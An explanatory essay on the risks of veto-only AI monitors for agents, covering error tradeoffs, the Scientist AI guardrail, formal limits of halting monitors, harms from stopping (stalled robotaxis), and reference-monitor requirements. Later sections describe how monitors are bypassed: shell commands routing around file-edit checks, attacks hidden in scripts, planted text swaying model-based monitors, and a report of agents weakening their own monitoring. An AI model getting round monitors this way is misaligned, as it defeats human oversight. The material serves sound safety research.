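# Are veto-only AI monitors low-risk? The hazards of the power to block

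## What is a veto-only AI monitor, and why is it thought to be low-risk?

An AI monitor is a system that inspects another AI system's inputs, outputs or proposed actions and gives a verdict on them. The need for monitors grew as AI systems went from answering questions to working as agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A monitor is veto-only if it can block or flag what it inspects but cannot propose, alter or carry out actions. Many people conclude that such a monitor can do little harm, since its worst mistake seems to be a needless refusal.

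### Between proposal and effect

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor that the AI company Anthropic attached to its coding agent, Claude Code, and gives an everyday example. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some kept on the programmer's own machine and others on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

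Such a command has no effect until other software runs it, because the agent is a language model and its output is text. Before the software runs the command, the monitor receives it along with some context and returns a verdict to allow or block it. The software runs the command only if the monitor allows it, so a block leaves the server as it was. Anthropic's monitor would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible.

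Designers differ on how much context they give the monitor. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the monitor receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action. Anthropic gives its monitor the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot influence the monitor's decision.

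### Forms of verdict

The mildest verdict is a flag, which lets the action proceed but reports it to someone. OpenAI runs a system of this type on its internal coding agents. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the system reviews each session after it has ended, when the commands have already run, and sends suspicious cases to people.

A block stops the action before it takes effect, and the agent usually gets another try. In *OSGuard*, the monitor returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. OpenAI instructs its coding agent Codex to respond to a denial by finding a materially safer path or by stopping to ask the user.

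A monitor can also hold an action until a person has reviewed it. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), another benchmark for agents, combines holding with blocking. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the monitor permanently blocks the call and forwards the whole history to a human. Anthropic's software hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If no user is present, it ends the session, which also prevents any remaining harmless steps.

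The distinction between flagging and blocking matters more than finer distinctions. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which often works by detecting failures and correcting them afterwards. It adds that oversight meant to prevent harm still needs control somewhere. A monitor that only flags can therefore prevent harm only if whoever reads the flags can act on them in time.

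Few of these systems are strictly veto-only. In *OSGuard*, a block comes with an explanation that can steer the agent's next attempt, and *OSGuard* presents this as a benefit. *GuardianAgentBench* includes "corrective feedback" as a separate verdict alongside pass and block. The argument for low risk covers only the veto, so it does not apply to any text the monitor sends back.

### Two kinds of error

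A false positive is a harmless action or request that the monitor blocks or flags. A false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless actions that the monitor stops, and the false-negative rate is the share of all harmful actions that it misses.

Lowering a monitor's false positive rate tends to raise its false negative rate, and vice versa, because harmful and harmless actions often look alike. A command that deletes branches on a server has the same wording whether or not the user wanted it. A monitor can therefore only estimate how likely an action is to be harmful, and its designer has to choose the threshold at which it blocks. A lower threshold stops more harmful actions but also more harmless ones. Better information or judgement can reduce both errors, but moving the threshold only trades one for the other. Anthropic's two-stage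 design still involves this tradeoff. A fast filter errs toward blocking, and a slower check of whatever it caught removes most of the false positives but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

The share of a monitor's blocks that are mistaken depends on how common harmful actions are, as well as on the monitor's error rates. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, to a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and a false-negative rate of 10 per cent. The monitor blocks 9 of the harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones. It classifies about 99 per cent of the actions correctly, but more than nine in ten of its blocks are mistaken.

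### The case for low risk

The argument starts from the fact that a veto-only monitor can only block actions the agent proposes. Even if the monitor is badly trained or has aims of its own, it cannot delete a file or send a message. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, puts the idea more generally on its research page, where it describes agency as resting on affordances (the means of acting on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. A veto-only monitor may need considerable intelligence to recognise a dangerous command, but it has almost no affordances.

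The claim holds for each single action but not for a whole task, because an agent that is blocked will try something else, which it might never have tried otherwise. It also depends on what the monitor replaces. If the agent would otherwise run unchecked, the monitor only removes actions, but if a careful human would otherwise approve each step, the monitor may allow actions the human would have stopped. OpenAI describes the monitor in Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since it takes over decisions a person used to make without widening the agent's permissions.

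The output is also tiny. The first stage of Anthropic's monitor answers yes or no with a single token, the smallest unit of text that a language model writes. Its verdicts on fifty actions hold at most fifty bits, roughly the information in six typed characters. That is too little for a working program, a stolen password or a persuasive letter, all of which an ordinary model can produce in one reply.

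Finally, people can check a monitor against a simple record of each decision, which contains the proposed action, the context and the verdict. An auditor can count the refusals, rerun the same inputs, or ask a person to judge the same cases blind. Evaluating an agent, by contrast, may require the auditor to reconstruct a plan that spans hundreds of steps.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for relying on such a monitor for safety. The paper attributes the danger of advanced AI to the combination of great capability and agency, and proposes building a system with only the capability. This "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. The paper proposes using it for scientific research, for help with research on safer AI, and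 as a guardrail that verifies an AI's outputs before they can affect the real world.

The guardrail first lists the plausible readings of a safety rule, since rules in ordinary language are ambiguous. It then estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of those readings, and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. If the rule is "do not destroy other people's work" and the command is to delete branches on the server, the rule could protect only work that exists nowhere else, or anything a colleague might still be using. The guardrail would reject the deletion if it were likely enough to violate at least one of these readings, so ambiguity in the rule makes rejection more likely.

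In the near term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models to serve as the guardrail, though they admit these are not perfectly reliable. In the long run they want a system trained from scratch, because a model that learned by imitating people might have picked up human drives. They call the guardrail a valuable extra line of defence, but do not promise that it would make a powerful agent safe, especially one that hides its goals. The proposal also sometimes goes beyond a veto, since a risky action would be "blocked or replaced", and rejection might mean handing over to a simpler AI with narrower bounds.

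A mathematical version followed in 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Before the surrounding software releases an answer, it uses the same predictor to compare two futures, one in which the answer goes out and one in which the system abstains. For a harmful event H that the designers have specified, the software withholds the answer whenever

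logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | abstain) ≥ α,

where logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) and α is a threshold that the designers choose. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the rule with a user who asks whether a certain procedure would yield a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance that the procedure works at 55 per cent, and the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30 per cent. LawZero gives no figure for the chance of harm without an answer. If it were 1 per cent, the difference would come to about 3.7 in natural logarithms, and with any α below that the user would get no prediction.

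The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that, even behind the guardrail, raises the log-odds of H by more than a set amount over constant abstention. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the data about equally well, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. The paper argues that both quantities are small because serious harm would take many wrong approvals that fit together. In its example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users to cause the harm. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The number is only an illustration, since real errors need not be independent,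 and neither quantity in the bound can be computed directly in practice.

This is the strongest case that veto-only monitors are low-risk, and it concerns only wrong approvals. The paper's measure of danger compares a system with one that always abstains, so a system that withheld every answer would score exactly zero. The theorem does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes, deliberate misuse, or deployments in which several such predictors interact.

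LawZero intends to use this idea. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its research director Iulian Serban calls the system "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier AI and says it will block actions it finds harmful. The organisation began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports C$300 million in later funding from the governments of Canada and Germany.

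Companies have deployed monitors built from ordinary language models. Anthropic made its monitor the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's counterpart in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. It is a separate agent that approves or denies Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox, the closed-off area in which Codex may work freely. OpenAI reports that the agent approves around 99 per cent of the actions it reviews.

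### Five premises

The argument that a veto-only monitor can do little harm because it can only block actions depends on five premises, which its proponents rarely spell out.

1. Stopping leaves the world in an acceptable state. In their 2026 paper Bengio and colleagues make this assumption openly. Their comparison with abstention presupposes a setting where withholding is the conservative option and where nothing happens by default. Where abstention itself carries risk, they write, the threshold needs a separate analysis.

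2. Wrong blocks are cheap. Anthropic holds that in Claude Code "a false positive costs a single retry", because the agent usually finds another path. The premise has to hold for the sum of all needless blocks, including those whose cost falls on someone other than the agent's user.

3. Outsiders cannot trigger blocks at will. Agents read web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote, and some of that text may reach the monitor. LawZero expects familiar tricks to lose their grip on its predictor, which would treat the words "ignore all previous instructions" merely as evidence that someone wrote them. The formal safety argument, however, leaves out hostile queries and prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an AI system will read.

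4. Refusals give no control over outcomes. The thought is that a monitor without means of acting cannot bring about a result of its own choosing. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues conceded a neighbouring point about AI systems that only answer questions: people act on the answers, so such a system can influence the world after all. The premise denies that a series of yes-or-no verdicts gives comparable influence.

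5. The monitor is always consulted and cannot be altered. A veto protects nothing if the agent can reach the same result by an unguarded route, or can edit the monitor's rules. Computer security has an old name for a checking mechanism built to meet these demands, the reference monitor.

Each premise can be tested separately, because each can fail while the others hold. For example, a monitor that no agent can bypass may still halt a job at the worst possible moment, and one whose mistakes have almost no consequences may be easy to bypass. A failure of any of the first four premises would mean that blocking itself does harm. If the fifth fails, harmful actions that people believed the monitor would stop get through.

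## Is it always safe to stop an action?

Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a mechanism that can only watch a program run and stop it can guarantee only that certain bad things never happen. This matters for the first premise of the low-risk argument, that stopping leaves the world in an acceptable state. When harm comes from inaction, a monitor that can only veto cannot prevent it and may cause it.

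### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider describes a program's execution as a finite or infinite sequence of steps. A step can be as small as one memory access or as large as a whole operation, so the description also fits an AI agent that issues commands. The mechanism receives each step just before it happens and either lets it through or ends the program. Firewalls and operating system access checks work this way. The mechanism can use everything the program has done so far, but it has no information about what the program will do next or could have done instead.

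A policy separates acceptable executions from unacceptable ones. Write P for the set of acceptable executions. P is a safety property if it requires that some bad thing never happens, so that every violation shows after finitely many steps and nothing later can repair it. Formally, for every execution σ outside P there is a number i such that

σ[..i] τ ∉ P for every continuation τ,

where σ[..i] stands for the first i steps of σ. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Whatever a finite execution σ contains, some continuation τ still makes στ acceptable. "The agent never deletes a shared branch" is a safety property, and "the agent eventually answers the user" is a liveness property.

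Schneider's proof starts from the fact that the mechanism observes a single execution. It can therefore enforce only rules that can be judged for each execution separately. This excludes some rules about leaks. Whether a program's output reveals a password depends on what the output would have been with a different password, and a single execution doesn't contain that information.

Suppose the first five steps of an execution are unacceptable by themselves, but a sixth would make the whole execution acceptable. The mechanism cannot predict the sixth step, and the program might end after the fifth. The mechanism therefore has to forbid the first five steps, which also rules out the acceptable six-step execution. So it can enforce a policy exactly only if every continuation of an unacceptable beginning is also unacceptable.

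The mechanism also has to reject a bad execution after some finite number of steps, because it stops nothing while it is still waiting. Together these conditions define a safety property. No mechanism of this type can enforce any other kind of policy.

Schneider's theorem still applies to a language model that can guess what an agent is about to do, although the mechanisms Schneider had in mind could not do this. The guess is based on the same history, so the verdict still depends only on the execution so far. The theorem would not cover a monitor that could analyse the agent's whole program, and Schneider left open how much power such information adds. Letting the agent try something else after a block, as current coding monitors do, does not expand what a monitor can enforce. Schneider found that a mechanism free to notify the program instead of ending it can enforce no more policies than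 one that must end it.

One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The mechanism needs only two states. The first permits every step. When the program reads a file, the mechanism moves to the second, which permits everything except sending, and it ends any program that tries to send. This would guarantee that an agent could not send messages after reading a confidential document, provided that the rule covers every way of sending a message, including low-level ones.

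In another example, from electronic commerce, the rule is that after a customer pays, the seller may do nothing except deliver the service. A mechanism can enforce this by stopping the seller from taking any other action. But a seller that takes the money and then does nothing has not broken the rule. The customer would want a stronger rule, that payment guarantees service. This is not a safety property, because delivery could still come however long the customer has waited. If the mechanism halts the seller between payment and delivery, perhaps because it misclassified the delivery, the customer loses the money even though the seller has complied with the rule.

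### Over-blocking and deadlines

Forbidding more executions cannot violate a safety property, so a monitor that is stricter than the policy requires enforces the policy as well as an exact one. Schneider warns that the extra strictness can have "potentially significant adverse consequences", and his extreme case is a policy that permits no execution. Anyone who evaluates a monitor only by the harmful actions it lets through would likewise give a perfect score to a monitor that blocks everything.

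In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) require a monitor to be both sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any execution that already obeys the policy. A monitor that only has to be sound can enforce any property by letting nothing happen, though, as they write, "often not in a useful manner". A false negative is a failure of soundness, while a false positive, or over-blocking, is a failure of transparency.

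A monitor that can only stop a program also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as deadlines. The requirement that nobody waits forever for a service is not a safety property, because the wait could always end in the next moment. The stricter requirement that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds is a safety property, since a violation is detectable as soon as the time limit passes. Schneider points out that a halting mechanism still cannot enforce it, because the mechanism can stop the program but not the passage of time.

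If the policy counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the mechanism can enforce it by halting the program just before the count reaches the limit. The program then takes no more steps, so it satisfies the policy but leaves the user waiting forever.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this observation into a general condition. It divides actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and those a monitor can only observe. No monitor can prevent the tick of a clock, and most can't prevent an administrator from deciding to change a user's permissions. A monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation comes from a controllable action.

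Suppose one policy forbids any login for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it without controlling the failure or the clock, because it only has to block logins until enough time has passed. Now suppose another policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request, and three units have passed without one. The monitor has no reason to intervene yet, because the delivery could still arrive in time. If the clock then ticks once more before the delivery, the policy is violated, and the monitor could not have prevented the tick.

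If an agent looks after a company's servers, a veto-only monitor can enforce the rule "do not restart a server within ten minutes of a failed backup", because restarting is the agent's own action and the monitor can block it. The monitor cannot enforce "restart a failed server within ten minutes", because it cannot make the agent act. Each time it wrongly blocks a restart, it also leaves the agent less time to meet the deadline.

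### Monitors with more than a veto

A monitor with more powers can enforce more policies. Ligatti and colleagues call Schneider's kind of mechanism a truncation automaton because it can only cut an execution short. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue, which is close to what a veto-only monitor does when the agent gets another try. An edit automaton can both drop actions and insert its own.

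*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) proves that edit automata can enforce every safety property that a computer can check and that permits a program to do nothing. They can also enforce some liveness properties and some properties that are neither safety nor liveness. The edit automaton holds back each action but behaves towards the program as if the action had gone through. When the sequence as a whole satisfies the policy, the automaton inserts all the actions it held back.

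A truncation automaton cannot enforce the rule that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit, because the program's earlier actions violate the rule until the audit happens. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back every action until the program requests the audit. If the program never requests one, none of its actions take effect.

A monitor cannot pretend that an action has happened if the action needs a response from outside. As Ligatti and colleagues note, it cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide not to send it. Pretending also fails for actions whose effect depends on when they happen. A monitor may also lack the passwords or keys it would need to insert an action.

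To avoid leaving tasks half done, a monitor would need the power to carry out actions, which a veto-only monitor lacks by definition. This is a problem for the argument that veto-only monitors are low-risk. A monitor that can only release actions the agent proposed is less dangerous than one that can insert any action, but it still gains control over when actions happen. Designers can instead give control of the timing to separate software that holds a task's effects until the task is complete.

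### A transfer stopped halfway

Suppose an agent moves $100 from account A to account B in two actions, a debit and a credit, and a monitor checks each one separately.

| | Account A | Account B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | $500 | $200 | $700 |
| After the debit | $400 | $200 | $600 |
| After the credit | $400 | $300 | $700 |

Suppose a transfer moves $100 between two accounts that hold $700 in total, first debiting one and then crediting the other. If the monitor blocks the debit, both balances stay the same and the user loses only time. If it allows the debit and blocks the credit, $100 is missing. The rule that the total stays at $700 holds before and after the transfer but not in between, so it is not a safety property. A monitor that can only halt could protect the total by blocking every debit, but this would prevent all transfers. Crediting first does not help,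 because blocking the debit would then leave $100 too much.

Now suppose the monitor wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless actions, independently at each step, and the agent does not retry. Of 10,000 legitimate transfers, the monitor stops about 100 at the debit and about 99 at the credit. The blocked debits cause some inconvenience, while the blocked credits leave about $9,900 unaccounted for. The false-positive rate is the same at both steps, so it doesn't reflect this difference in harm.

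A retry may solve the problem, as Anthropic expects for most false positives in Claude Code. But if the monitor keeps rejecting the credit, the agent has to pay the money back into account A, and the monitor must allow that too. If repeated blocks end the session first, the balances stay at $400 and $200.

Banks avoid this in their own databases by treating both steps as one transaction, so either both take effect or neither does. The danger remains when the steps run in separate systems. For example, an agent moving a traveller to another flight might cancel the old booking with one airline before the monitor blocks the purchase from the other.

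### Stalled robotaxis

Stopping can also cause problems for people who have nothing to do with the task. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask for confirmation before it proceeds, a precaution the company introduced during its early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and in some cases the delays added to the congestion.

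During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo cars froze mid-ride with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). Some stopped inside intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Waymo eventually suspended its service.

City officials examined the events at a hearing in March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three of the cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually. In at least one case, emergency staff trying to reach Waymo spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

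SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This is probably a count of stops rather than cars, because *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and Fortune puts the local fleet in the hundreds.

The confirmation requests went to Waymo's remote assistance service, not to an AI monitor, but they had the same effect as a fail-closed monitor, which stops actions when no verdict arrives. The requests may not have been the only cause of the stops. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and Waymo has not said how many of the stops came from waiting for an answer.

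For one car at one dark junction, waiting is probably safer than guessing. The harm came from many cars waiting at the same time, which checking each car separately does not account for. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets might require moving particular cars first. Waymo responded by reducing the number of confirmations its cars request. Wang quotes a Waymo director as saying that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars at dark lights no longer need to contact remote assistance.

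### The freezing robot

Roboticists had described a related failure fifteen years earlier. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied robots moving through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause call this the freezing robot problem.

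Many planners predict each pedestrian's path separately and keep the robot away from everywhere that person might go. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how these cautious predictions can together cover all the free space. Trautman and Krause argued that better prediction would not address the cause, because even a robot that knew every path perfectly might find no gap. People in a crowd make room for one another, and the gap opens only when the robot moves. Trautman and Krause's planner therefore models how people and robots jointly avoid each other.

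A follow-up, *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), compared planners in crowds of about one person per square metre. The cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot remotely. A state-of-the-art planner without a model of cooperation, the design prone to freezing, was also more dangerous when it moved. It behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative planner.

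An AI monitor can freeze an agent in a similar way if its objections are each reasonable but together rule out every available action. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 is vulnerable to this, because each additional plausible reading of a rule can only make rejection more likely. With many readings, the guardrail might reject every action, leaving the agent to do nothing even when that is unsafe.

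The release rule in their 2026 paper is a partial remedy, because it compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining. For example, a car at a dark junction might use the rule with a definition of harm that covers delayed ambulances as well as collisions. If the predictor put the chance of harm at 5 per cent for crossing and 20 per cent for waiting, the difference in log-odds would be about −1.6, and the car could cross under any positive threshold. But if the designers had counted only collisions as harm, waiting would almost always look safer, so the rule works only if someone has thought in advance about the damage that stopping can do.

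### Halting in a safe state

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". The article concerns human overseers, but a system also needs a safe state when an automatic monitor interrupts it. The article does not define a safe state, so developers have to work out what it would be for each system.

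The requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Technical standards that would help developers comply are also late. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

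### Which digital tasks can stop safely

Defenders of veto-only monitors can reply that lessons from cars and robots don't transfer well to software. Stopping a software agent seldom creates a physical hazard, as stopping a car in the road does, and many digital tasks have safe stopping points.

Stopping is most clearly safe when a task only reads, such as searching files, summarising documents or analysing data. If the monitor stops the task, the user doesn't get a result, but nothing else changes. Stopping work on a draft or a copy is nearly as safe. Leaving a draft email unsent harms nobody, and a programmer can discard half-finished code on a separate branch. A database transaction can also be stopped at any point before its final step, because none of its changes take effect until then.

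Longer jobs often have points between steps where it is safe to stop. Ligatti and colleagues describe policies that a running program may violate during a transaction but satisfies again by the end of it. If an agent is processing 100 invoices and the monitor stops it after the fortieth, 40 are complete and 60 are untouched. Stopping it partway through the forty-first could leave that invoice marked as paid when no money has moved.

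Stopping an agent just before an irreversible action, such as deleting branches on a server, is usually safe too, because the user can still take the action later. Much of what coding agents do probably falls into one of these groups, so Anthropic's low estimate of the harm from a false positive is plausible for coding.

Stopping is less likely to be safe when an agent is installing an update on a group of servers that must all run the same version, or changing a password in one system before changing it in the programs that use it. A block partway through can leave systems unable to work together. Tasks with an outside deadline may have no safe stopping point. If an agent is supposed to shut out an intruder or restart a failed service, the damage grows while it waits, even if it has not yet changed anything.

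To use safe stopping points, a monitor needs information about where they are. The command that credits account B may look the same whether or not the debit has gone through, so the monitor also needs the earlier commands and some idea of the steps still to come. The best time to block a transfer is before the debit, when blocking does the least harm. Blocking it then requires the agent to state its plan in advance and keep to it, but an agent's next step often depends on the result of the previous one.

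## What must be true of a monitor before its veto can be relied on?

The last premise of the low-risk argument is that every action reaches the monitor and nobody can tamper with it. Computer scientists worked out the requirements for a dependable checking mechanism in the 1970s, and researchers now apply them to monitors for AI agents.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share its computers. Many of these people wrote their own programs, so a hostile user could write one to find a way into secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

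Anderson wrote that the checking mechanism "must be tamper proof", "must always be invoked", and must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", which have to be complete.

If a program can tamper with the mechanism, it can approve its own requests. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) extends this concern to manual changes. If some programs may skip the check, they can do whatever it was meant to prevent, so Anderson counts them as part of the security mechanism and holds them to the same standards. If the mechanism is too large to test completely, nobody can know whether it works in every case.

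Anderson showed how a real system failed every requirement. On a Honeywell computer that ran the operating system GCOS III, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with this check switched off. GCOS III did not itself qualify as a reference monitor, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to test completely, and test attackers had broken into it several times. Anderson added that failed attacks do not show that a system is secure, because the attackers may have missed a flaw.

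Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and economy of mechanism requires a design simple enough to inspect. Least privilege limits each program to the permissions its task needs, which reduces the damage when a check fails. Fail-safe defaults mean that a system refuses any access that no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in such a system tends to cause a wrong refusal, which users soon notice, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions may let people in unnoticed. The case for veto-only monitors is similar. The argument suits file access because a user who is wrongly refused can usually complain and wait.

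### Does every action reach the monitor?

Many restrictions on current agents do not provide complete mediation. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with operating systems and found that 65 of 116 standard mechanisms were missing, most of them protections. Rules in an agent's instructions, such as a ban on editing files outside one folder, meet none of Anderson's requirements because they work only as long as the model follows them.

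Software checks left gaps too. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, when the file-editing tool refused to change a file, the change still went through the shell, the program that runs typed commands, because the check applied only to the file-editing tool.

Designers can close such gaps by placing the check where every action must pass through it. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026) is the only connection between the model and the server that runs its tools. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes cloud systems that refuse any change made without a broker's credentials, so an agent that finds a route around the broker still cannot change anything. But such credentials also let the broker make changes itself, so a designer who wants a veto-only monitor has to let separate software hold them.

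Even a monitor that every action must pass through may not learn what an action does. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool presented as a way to check whether a code change is well formed. The tool performs the check but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. A monitor that receives only the call and its result has no evidence of the deletion.

Scripts cause the same problem, because the command that starts a script may not show what the script does. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source implementation of Anthropic's auto mode on recorded attacks and found that it missed the attacks hidden inside scripts. Running the command first to find out does not solve this by itself, since the script may delete a file or send out a password before the monitor can react.

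### Can text change the verdict?

An agent with broad access to a computer may be able to edit the monitor's rules or switch the monitor off. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. The usual defence is to run the monitor where the agent has no access, for example as a separate process or on another machine.

A monitor built from a language model needs more protection than that, because the text it reads can change its verdict even when its code and rules stay the same. Li and colleagues found that a model-based permission monitor received text that the agent controlled. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its monitor's input for this reason. AgentBouncer's monitor receives the agent's explanations, the user's task and the current tool call, but not the output of earlier tools.

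Joos and Pradel found that 14.12 per cent of attacks succeeded when attackers planted text in the task description, compared with 7.06 per cent when they used other methods. The difference came mostly from actions that were not clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file, because the planted text made these actions look like part of the task. The model still rejected obviously harmful actions, such as overwriting stored passwords for a cloud account.

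Withholding text from a monitor can also let attacks through. AgentBouncer shows its model which file a program is trying to write to, but not what the program will write. Five of 20 attempts succeeded in putting malicious code into a file that runs whenever a user opens a shell, because the model lacked the information to judge them. More context can improve the verdict, but it also gives attackers another place to plant text.

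### Can anyone verify a language model?

Anderson considered a few hundred thousand instructions too many to test completely. A large language model has billions of learned numbers, and they do not correspond to rules an inspector could read one by one.

Even if someone could analyse every number in a large model, proving its verdicts correct would require an exact statement of which verdicts are correct, and for many actions nobody has one. *Kairos* (2026) points out that whether an action is authorised often depends on what the user intended, which the monitor's designers cannot specify in advance.

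Testing a monitor gives an error rate for the cases tested but no guarantee for other cases, which an attacker will look for. A monitor can also give different results on the same case, as Sistla and colleagues observed when they ran auto mode repeatedly on identical recordings.

Researchers have instead proved properties of the software around the model. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), a monitor allows an action if a written contract permits it given what has happened so far, and denies it otherwise. The paper proves that the actions which take effect satisfy the contract, whatever the agent proposes. The proof assumes nothing about the language model, but it does assume that every action passes through the monitor and that other software describes each action to the monitor correctly. A deletion hidden from the monitor could therefore still violate the contract.

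### Rules for tool calls

Two designs from 2025 established this approach for AI agents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which derives a plan from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any emails or web pages that might contain planted instructions. A restricted interpreter then runs the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that rules can limit where it may go. The security argument is about the flow of control and data, and it holds only if the interpreter, the rules and the user's request are sound.

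*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes planted instructions meant to divert agents. A fixed plan suits errands better than programming, where the next step often depends on which test has just failed.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change during a task. A language model writes the first set from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Ordinary software checks the name and arguments of each tool call against the current rules and blocks any call they do not allow.

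Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes to allow reading emails and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows it and proposes to allow sending emails, a logic solver detects that the new rules would permit more than the old ones, and the change needs approval.

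Shi and colleagues prove that without approval the set of permitted calls can only shrink. If P is the set allowed now and P′ the set after an unapproved update, then

P′ ⊆ P.

On AgentDojo, 6 per cent of Progent's updates needed approval. The guarantee depends on whoever approves them, and Progent can run with automatic approval, which removes this protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent does not address attacks through the agent's text output, because it checks only tool calls.

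*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) adds rules about where a value came from and how often the agent may use a permission. In its main example, an agent has to send the public part of a confidential report to Alice once. The rules require that the text come from a function that selects the public fields, that the address come from a designated directory, and that the agent make at most one attempt. A failed attempt counts, so the agent cannot retry.

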